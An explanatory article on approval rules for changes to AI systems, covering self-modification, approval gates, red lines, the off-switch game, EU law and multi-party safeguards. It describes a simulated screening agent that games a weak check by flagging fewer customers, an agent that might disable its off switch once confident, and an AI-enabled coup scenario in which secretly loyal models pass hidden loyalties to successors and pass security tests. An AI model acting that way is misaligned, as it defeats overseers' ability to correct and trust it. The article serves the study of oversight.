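# Human approval and multi-party approval for changes to advanced AI systems

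## What can be changed in an AI system, and how an approval works

An AI system, as sold in late 2026, is a trained model and the software around it. Developers continually change both by training new versions, rewording the model's instructions, connecting tools, and widening or narrowing what the system may do. Some systems now propose or make such changes themselves. Under a human approval rule, a change takes effect only after a person with authority over it agrees; multi-party approval requires two or more people or bodies to agree. Banks and software teams have long used such rules. The dispute over AI is about how far they apply to systems that can produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

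### The parts of a system

A change is any alteration to a system's weights, training code, instructions, tools, permissions or monitoring. The table gives an example of a change to each part. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds | Training a model further on records of its own successful work | The developer's training staff, or anyone once the developer publishes the weights |
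| Training code and data | The programs, texts and scoring rules that produce the weights | Taking one kind of text out of the training set | The developer's researchers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it | Telling a shop's chatbot to stop quoting prices | The developer, or a business that builds on the model |
| Model specification | A developer's written description of how its model should behave | Rewording the rule on when to refuse a request | The developer's policy and research staff |
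| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions | Shortening how much of an old conversation the model receives | Product engineers, or customers who build their own |
| Permissions | The files, accounts and networks the system may touch | Letting a coding agent install software | An administrator, and often the user |
| Monitoring | The logs, tests and alarms through which people follow the system | Raising the score at which an alarm reaches a person | The operator's security or safety staff |

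Authority over these parts varies widely. The head of a company decides whether to train a new model at all. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant chiefly to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. A system prompt, by contrast, may be text on a customer's own computer.

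A change to one part of a system can also affect another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to answers given without it. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. The training of GPT-5.5 had already begun by then, so OpenAI added a line against the habit to the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, and published a command that lets users remove that line. Nobody had approved the habit itself, since a reviewer of the original change would have seen a reward for playfulness.

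A system can also change while its weights stay the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium to cut delays. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision in April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, attributed this and two other faults to the harness rather than the models. An approval rule that covered only new models would have missed the changes that caused all three.

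### Approving an action and approving a change

The word "approval" covers both approving an AI system's action and approving a change to the system, and people often confuse the two. In an example from *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026), an airline's agent cancels bookings without asking the customer, and the repair is to add "confirm before any cancellation" to its system prompt. Once that line is live, the agent asks the customer to approve each cancellation, and each answer applies to one booking and leaves the agent unchanged. Whoever let the line go live approved a change to the agent, which affects every booking from then on and which no customer sees.

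The example also shows that control over changes includes control over action approvals. Anyone who can delete that line can remove every later confirmation at once.

Some actions also change the system. When a coding agent installs a package, it gains the ability to do whatever the package can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this a moving target, because a person grants authority to an agent with one set of abilities, but the agent has a different set when it makes its next call. The danger grows when the agent has read a web page or file with hostile instructions hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection. If those instructions lead the agent to add a tool, they expand what it can do for the rest of the session.

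### Self-modification in late 2026

Self-modification is a change that an AI system proposes or makes to itself or to its successor. Much of it happens in the text and code around the model, including "skills", which are stored bundles of instructions, tools and know-how for one type of task. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, rates it as low risk for a system to choose among existing skills, medium to write new ones, high to edit its own system prompt, and very high to alter its own weights or architecture. Roitman would confine prompt editing and weight updates to research, but the commercial platform that Wang and Qi built at the software company Uniphore can already put prompt edits live with no person involved.

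Research systems go further. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a lead agent reviews each finished round of experiments and can propose edits to the harnesses used, giving reasons and citing the evidence. It may also propose no edits. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on an earlier system whose agents rewrote their own code using instructions from a fixed, human-written procedure. In *Hyperagents*, the agents can edit that procedure too.

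Designers limit such editing in different ways. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent to make one focused change to itself and to leave the tests alone. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, gives the updating program no permission to weaken its own acceptance test. An instruction works only as long as the agent follows it, so it is a weak safeguard against the agent's own mistakes.

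Models also write code that goes into their successors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he expects that each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent it in its full form.

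### A ladder of authority

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) grades systems on three levels by how much authority they have to revise themselves. The scheme separates who makes a decision from who may change the decision-maker. For example, a neural network that decides thousands of times a second what to keep in a computer's memory has no authority to revise anything if only engineers can retrain or replace it.

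- Self-tuning: the system adjusts settings within code that stays fixed, like a program that learns when to switch on more servers. When no setting works any longer, performance sinks and nothing in the system registers why.
- Self-rewriting: the system writes new code for the same job, behind the same connections to everything else. Tan requires a detector that signals when tuning has stopped working, a check on every revision, and a verified fallback to return to.
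- Self-architecting: the system redesigns itself, including the connections against which people wrote the checks. Tan regards this rung as aspirational, because the checker itself then needs checking.

A level is weak if a person or a schedule starts each revision, and strong if the system starts it. People keep control of the system's purpose at every level. On this scale, an agent that edits its own harness is self-rewriting, and *Hyperagents* leans toward the level above.

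Tan designed the ladder for databases, schedulers and similar software, so applying it to language models requires care. Retraining a network counts as self-tuning, the lowest rung, because weights are settings under fixed code. But most of a language model's abilities are in its weights. Roitman puts changes to them at the top of the risk scale, and Wang and Qi require human sign-off for them. The ladder ranks changes by authority, so a bad change on a low rung can do more harm than one on a higher rung.

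### One change, from proposal to rollback

An approval gate is a point where a change or action stops until someone authorised lets it through. A small change to Claude Code in April 2026 is a useful example of the stages because it was a bad change.

Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, Anthropic proposed a system-prompt line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. *RegenHarness* says a full proposal should also identify the component affected, the records that prompted the change, the intended effect and the version to go back to. Separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that nobody controls all its stages, matters from the proposal stage on. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) says the power to approve lasting updates should stay separate from the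 ability to propose them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides the work further, according to who may propose, approve, implement, interrupt or revoke.

Next comes the evidence. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure. The team freezes the candidate before drawing the test sample, so that nobody can tune it to the test, and fixes two margins beforehand: δ, the smallest gain worth having, and ε, the largest loss it will accept. The candidate passes if three conditions hold:

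- on at least one target, the measured improvement is δ or more;
- on every protected ability, performance falls by no more than ε;
- every mandatory check, such as those on tool permissions and required approvals, comes out true.

Even this rule protects only the abilities that the tests measure. After release, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The choice of tests matters even more when an agent writes its own, so *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds an outside audit on examples hidden from the agent.

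With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. The agent in *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026), a materials-science project, needs two such decisions before it can alter its own skills or procedures. First, a person approves a limited trial. The agent runs the trial, restores the old version and reports the results. A person then adopts the change, declines it or asks for more data, which requires a new plan and a fresh approval. Gong and colleagues insist that passing the tests is evidence for a decision and does not itself authorise anything. Reviewers at this stage can suffer from approval fatigue, a decline in attention when people must approve many mostly harmless things, and automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

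When several people decide, the rule must set a quorum, which is the number of approvers, m out of n, who must agree before a change can go ahead. If the quorum is two out of three, no one can approve a change alone, and one person's absence doesn't block it. Blocking a change takes n − m + 1 refusals, so raising m makes any change easier to block, whether it is good or bad.

A gate can let some changes through without a person reviewing each one. An automated reviewer is software, usually another AI model, that allows a change, blocks it or escalates it. A pre-approved change is one of a kind that people have authorised in advance, within stated limits. Wang and Qi's platform combines the two. Edits to prompts, tools and skills may go live unattended if the platform has kept the old version and measured how well its automated reviewer agrees with a trusted one. If either condition is not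 met, the platform refuses to make the edit live and records what was missing, so that a person can see what is waiting.

Execution followed on 16 April, when Anthropic shipped the line with the new model. At this stage, safeguards must ensure that the running version is the one the reviewer saw and that no change can bypass approval. A human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it, also has a role here. A slow release gives that person time to step in, and Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

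The record lets people reconstruct a change afterwards. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) asks for a record that links the model that generated the change, the prompt or memory it used, the difference in code, the data and test versions, the results and the decision. Open review, in which a team publishes a change and its history so that outsiders can examine it, depends on such a record. Anthropic found the faulty line by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each removal, and then built tools to make prompt changes easier to audit.

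Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a bad change. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after release. Wang and Qi measured how much a rollback repairs, using prompt edits to a simulated airline agent. Restoring a saved copy returned behaviour to within its normal variation. When the system had to write a new undo without the copy, the share of tasks that returned to their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower. While the edits were live, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary variation, some for better and some for worse. A rollback cannot reverse what the system has already done, such as paying a refund or, in a robot's case, breaking an object.

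### Five positions

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about where human judgment belongs in them.

- A person should approve every consequential decision and every self-improvement before it takes effect.
- Several people should have to agree, since a single approver can err, give way to pressure or act in bad faith.
- Developers should publish changes and their history, so that outsiders can find what the team has overlooked.
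- Software should review most changes and send the riskiest to people, whose attention is too scarce to spend on everything.
- Approval is the wrong place for the safeguard, and the effort should go into limiting what a system can do whatever anyone has approved.

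## The case for a person approving every consequential decision and every self-improvement

The argument for having a person approve each important step starts from competition. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk by OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023), considered what could go wrong even if developers succeed at alignment. Schulman expected AI to outperform people at basically all jobs. Companies run by AI would then outpace companies run by people, because AI systems decide faster and don't need comparable pay or motivation. Owners would have strong economic reasons to hand over more and more decisions, and armies and governments might face the same pressure. People could end up deciding very little even if every system did what its owner intended.

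### Schulman's leash

Schulman's remedy was to build capable systems with a limit on their own autonomy, which he called a leash. Suppose a system that manages a warehouse concludes that it should dismiss a supervisor. Under the leash it would proceed as follows:

1. The system recognises the dismissal as a consequential action, because it significantly affects a person.
2. It stops. Schulman conceded that "leash" is a slight misnomer, since the model itself enforces the limit.
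3. It explains to a human why it proposes the dismissal and what the costs and benefits are. If the person lacks the background, the system teaches it.
4. It may set a quiz to check that the person has understood.
5. It goes ahead only if the person approves.

The teaching and the quiz make this far more demanding than a confirmation box, which people can click without reading. They also create a weakness that Schulman did not discuss, because the system requesting approval writes the lesson. If it has misread the supervisor's record, it will probably teach the same mistake to the person who is supposed to catch it.

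Schulman thought developers could start right away. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site protects its user against phishing and gives people practice with approvals. He judged the full proposal challenging but feasible with the alignment methods of 2023.

He also called the idea deeply flawed. A leash slows things down, so companies would face heavy pressure to drop it. He worried most that regulators would be pressured to stop AI from doing work it should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, where trains still carry conductors because their union lobbied for it. If every occupation did the same, much of the benefit of AI would disappear. Competition would loosen the leash wherever rivals move fast, and lobbying would tighten it wherever a profession is well organised, but neither has much to do with how dangerous a decision is.

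### The Beijing red line

The leash governs what a system does in the world. Three months later, a group of scientists proposed a similar condition for changes to the system itself. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the proposal.

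The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerns self-replication and self-improvement. An AI must not "be able to" do either unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that trains its successor.

The rule's wording is stricter than it looks. The phrase "be able to" limits capability, so a developer would cross the line by building a system that could improve itself unasked, even if the system never did. The rule also requires human assistance as well as approval, so people have to take part in the work. If each version of Claude built the next without human involvement, as Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks could happen, that would cross the Beijing line even with a manager's written consent.

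Another red line rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. Without this rule, a person might approve an improvement based on a false account of it.

To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit. Developers would have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. The statement does not specify who the approving human should be or whether one approval can cover a whole programme of changes.

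### Restricting closed loops

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, uses control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-regulating systems, to argue for a similar rule. A closed-loop system receives the results of its own actions as input and can adjust to them, while an open-loop system carries out its plan regardless. An open-loop machine that makes too few paperclips will keep making too few until someone improves it, and at that point a person can ask whether the improvement is a good idea. The post therefore proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, probably through a moratorium aimed especially at systems that improve themselves or train other systems. The post guesses, without a supporting calculation, that this might make the world 20% safer.

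The post lists several objections to its own proposal:

- No physical system is completely open-loop.
- Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them.
- A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through memory and context.
- A closed-loop system might pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control.
- People will go on improving open-loop systems, which could become dangerous anyway.

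The objection about memory matters more now that agents edit their own prompts and harnesses, which a rule about training alone would miss.

One commenter pointed out that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems are closed-loop too. Engineers keep these systems safe by capping how far and how fast a controller may move a setting. A general ban on closed-loop systems would cover all of them. This practice suggests a milder rule, in which people approve a loop's limits but not each adjustment within them.

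Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, designed a loop of this restricted kind for AI agents that screen bank customers. The loop may edit only the harness, not the weights, because a reviewer can read an edit to instructions but cannot break a weight update into named changes. When a regulator reinterprets a rule, people write the new version of the rule, and the loop searches for edits that satisfy it. An automatic gate tests each candidate edit on past cases and records the result.

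In 90 simulated runs, which used a random search in place of a language model, the loops proposed 7,449 changes. The gate admitted 144, and none of them increased errors on cases kept back for checking. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check that visible errors had fallen, the same loops admitted 309 harmful changes. In 49 runs, the agent cut its false alarms by flagging fewer customers and missed more than a tenth of those it should have flagged.

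Akhtyamov lets the bank choose whether to require human sign-off. A bank that required it would have faced 144 decisions, fewer than two per run. A person can approve every self-improvement without reading every proposal if a good test removes most of them first.

### What later campaigns kept and dropped

The Beijing line had a looser successor in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its examples include a ban on systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording still requires human consent but not human assistance, and "significantly" exempts small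 improvements. The campaign credits the example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, although the scientists in Beijing had made no exception for them.

A year later the demand had moved further from individual approval. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council that a very few men control AI, with hardly any limits on that control (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute statement, Brakel (2026) took up Türk's further demand that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. AI Safety Connect and the two organisers of the 2025 campaign ask governments for a common threshold that independent bodies can verify, in their joint *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

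Neither statement asks for a person to approve each change. A threshold is looser than the Beijing rule for small improvements, which would need nobody's consent, but stricter for large ones, which would be unlawful even if a company manager approved them. The switch makes sense given the campaigners' complaint that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, because "explicit human approval" could come from an employee of the company that profits from the change. In the same week, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. The organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations, with about three months left before the 2025 campaign's deadline.

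### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face would set limits on AI development according to how much control people give up. They sorted systems into five levels. At the lowest, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the next three levels, it chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

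The team then examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For some, the effect was mixed. A more autonomous assistant can save more time, for example, but it can also make more errors that someone has to find. For privacy, safety and security, the risks only grew. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and concluded that people should always keep some control. They relied on published research and product descriptions, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

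One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human judgment, but those people had a second source of information. A reviewer who sees only what the AI system provides is in a weaker position.

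The proposal is also hard to apply to the coding agents of 2026, which continually write and run new code. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether their permissions actually limit what they can do. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems, so their argument supports keeping people in control without requiring approval before every step.

### What waiting for an answer is worth

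Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the case for deferring to people a mathematical form. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a human. The robot is uncertain about U, while the human knows it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
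- It can announce the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never the worse choice:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every possible case, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. If the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The human's answer is information the robot gets without giving anything up, and such information cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it well.

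The same calculation applies to a change in an AI system. Suppose a change is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Making it without review has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a team without a reviewer should not make it. A perfect reviewer would approve it only if it is good, which raises the expected value of proposing it to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer passes every good change and catches a share d of the bad ones, the proposal is worth

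9 − 10(1 − d)

At d = 0.5 that is 4, and at d = 0.1 it is 0, the same as making no change. At d = 0 it is −1 again, and the team now believes that someone has checked. Schulman's lessons and quizzes are meant to raise d, but finding out how high d is among real reviewers would take experiments.

Reviewers also reject good changes. If they approve only a share g of them, the value falls to 9g − 10(1 − d). A reviewer who decides by coin toss has g = d = 0.5, which gives −0.5. Careless review can therefore be worse than freezing all changes, which gives 0.

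Review matters less if the chance of harm in the example is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Adopting the change unreviewed is then worth 8.9, and a perfect reviewer raises that to 9.9. Review adds at most 1, so the team is better off without it if the reviewer's time is worth more than that. The inequality strongly supports reviewing changes where the chance of harm multiplied by its size is large, but it doesn't justify reviewing every change unless review is free.

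The model assumes not only that review takes no time or effort, but also that a single human makes a single decision and knows whether the action is good. It also assumes that the robot aims only to benefit that human and cannot mislead them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

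The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

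Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the human is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers closely follow the action's real value, but not when the robot is confident and the human is unreliable.

If a system enforces the approval requirement on itself and only weighs benefits, it has less and less reason to wait for approval as it becomes better informed than its reviewers. Designers could make the system less sure of itself, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and modern agents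 can choose from a great many.

### Who decides what is consequential

Schulman acknowledged that someone would have to define "consequential", and gave a sufficiently large transaction and firing someone as examples. Under the leash, the model also has to apply the definition, because it must classify an action as consequential before it can stop. If it misclassifies one as routine, no person is told.

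A limit on transaction size is simple to state but easy to get round, since ten small payments can add up to one large one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps which look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. Changes to AI systems raise the same problem, because a definition of "consequential" based on expected effects will miss changes whose effects nobody expected. The reward behind OpenAI's goblins looked like a minor matter of style, and few people would have listed a cap on the length of Claude's answers as a consequential change.

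The Beijing statement covers every improvement, large or small, so someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. An agent that saves a note about a user's preferences may do its job better the next day. If such notes count, people will have to approve thousands of trivial changes, and if they don't, a system could change a great deal through its notes without approval.

A more workable rule would require approval for every change by default and let people list kinds of change that are exempt. Mistakes in the list would then mostly cause delays. The rule should cap the combined effect of exempt changes, so that a system cannot make a large change in small pieces, and should prevent the system from influencing what goes on the list.

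### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for assessing whether people qualify for credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the organisation that uses the system.

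Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

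None of these four paragraphs requires a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop is enough to satisfy them. The article also requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain biometric identifications. The Act is therefore much weaker than Schulman's proposal. According to the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act's duty on automation bias is also difficult to enforce, and the law pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

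Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends largely on how companies describe their own products. Some systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of a product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for convenience or better performance is excluded. Other systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). Their providers must still enter them in an EU database, but now have to supply less information, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

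Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the amending regulation, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most high-risk systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

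## The case for requiring several people to agree

Requiring one person to approve each change gives no protection if that person wants to make a harmful change. Supporters of multi-party approval worry most about insiders with authority, such as an official who oversees an AI project or the chief executive of an AI company. Such a person could quietly change whom a powerful system serves. A chief executive who is also the approver could do this without breaking any rule.

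### How a secret loyalty could spread

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have until now needed other people, who can refuse to help. Their argument is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Davidson's research group, Forethought, gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. AI systems that replaced such commanders might obey one leader without hesitation.

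A leader could also hide the loyalty. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. This goes further than a backdoor, which sets off a fixed behaviour on a few rare inputs, because the system would pursue its real master's interests in whatever situation it met. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive might bring this about:

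1. The company hands its AI research to AI systems, and few people still follow the work in detail.
2. The chief executive, who has the most capable systems to himself, orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation builds its successor and passes the loyalty on. This step is easier than the one before it, since the systems doing the work no longer have any reason to object.
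4. Governments and armed forces buy the later models, which pass their security tests.
5. The models act for him once they control enough weapons or offices.

In 2025 the plan would probably have failed at the second step. Developers could train a model to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the work took enough technical effort that colleagues would have noticed. If the work is automated, there are no colleagues involved to notice it. Anthropic has since automated part of its development, with Claude now writing most of the code, but Claude is still some way from running all of it unobserved.

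In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10% but called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining two unlikely steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher because a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup. The estimate is too loose to support much, but his observation that there are few effective checks on the heads of AI companies is easier to assess. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it promoted political views Musk liked. The change was crude and people noticed it, but it is relevant here because it was made at the wish of one owner.

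### Dividing the work of building a model

Several proposed measures aim to prevent any one person from carrying out the second step alone. Davidson and colleagues would start with separation of duties. One team would write the model specification, a second would write the general code that turns any specification into training data, a third would produce the data for this particular model, and a fourth would train it. A member of the data team who wanted the model to favour the chief executive could slip in biased examples but could not reword the specification to justify them, and the training team could compare the examples with the specification. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to control the stages even after AI can do all the work.

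Dividing the work among four teams protects against a rogue engineer almost automatically. But all four teams may report to the chief executive, and the division protects against the chief executive only if a team can refuse an order without being fired.

They also propose having several people review all code used in developing a model. They argue that a loyalty sophisticated enough to survive testing would probably need very specific code, which a reviewer might recognise. They admit that two people could conspire, with one writing the code and the other approving it. Review by a second person therefore raises the number of people a plotter must recruit from zero to one. Whether it also catches more honest mistakes depends on how reviewers behave.

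During training and testing, companies make models without guardrails, which will help with anything they are asked to do. A leader with private access to one could ask it to plan a seizure of power or to insert a loyalty into its successor. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring permission from several people before anyone uses such a model, or allowing access only through an interface that records and monitors every request. A company could also avoid making these models, or make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

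They acknowledge that fine-tuning leaves a gap in their scheme. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, which can remove its guardrails, and technical staff do it all the time in ordinary research. Requiring three signatures for every run would greatly slow research, but requiring none would let anyone with fine-tuning access make the forbidden model without asking. They suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing each model afterwards, but concede that someone might design a run so that the resulting model passes the tests anyway, and call for more research.

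Fingerprints help detect tampering after training. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from all the weights, and even a tiny change to the weights produces a different code. The company stores the code in several safe places as soon as training ends, so that someone who alters the weights cannot easily replace every copy. Regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with the stored one shows whether the weights have changed. This cannot detect a loyalty introduced during training, because the original hash is computed from weights that already contain it. Each legitimate update also needs a new fingerprint, so somebody must have authority to issue it, and that authority needs the same protection as the weights.

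### Sharing authority outside the company

Because a chief executive can pressure employees, Davidson and colleagues would also give a say to people the executive does not employ. They want the company to have a strong and independent board. Contracts between the company and the government should let each side veto especially dangerous projects or releases, and regulation could require official approval for some of them. If a country merged its AI development into a single national project, they would add oversight by courts and legislative committees. The legislature might have to approve appointments to and removals from the top posts, and perhaps the most serious decisions. As an international precedent, they cite the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

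They propose a similar division for military AI, so that no single person commands enough autonomous force to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

An outside approver needs access to a model's training data as well as a vote. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team that could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with its training data found it. A legislator or regulator who sees only the finished model would be in the same position as the first team.

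The approver also needs to be able to refuse safely. Davidson and colleagues thought contracts between companies and governments especially promising, because they are fairly easy to put in place. Early in 2026 Anthropic used the kind of veto they had in mind when it rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Other companies will have noticed that the government can penalize a company for refusing.

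In his interview with Filan, Davidson described a version in which AI systems hold some of the votes. Two companies would train their systems separately, and each system would check the other for hidden loyalties. One company's system might control a military robot while the other's could only shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt two companies. The arrangement fails if both companies built their systems with help from the same AI, a danger that Davidson and colleagues had raised in their report.

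They acknowledge that many of these measures take time to set up and slow down work afterwards, and that detailed logs create legal risk because a court can demand them as evidence. They think less burdensome safeguards are more likely to last, because a leader who wants to remove a safeguard can point to such drawbacks. Forethought adds that rules for government AI could slow its adoption, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to foreign competitors.

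A determined leader could still remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would help anyway, because they expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if power became easy to seize. That is plausible, but their report offers no data on what share of would-be usurpers are opportunists.

### Collusion and absence

When m of n people must approve a change, abuse requires m people to collude, and an absence has the same effect as a refusal. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two people can abuse the system and two absences halt it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, abusing the system takes three people and halting it takes three absences.

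Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable when a decision is due. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so one approver being corrupt doesn't change the chance that another is. The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

| Rule | Colluders needed | Absences that stop action | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too many are absent |
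|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

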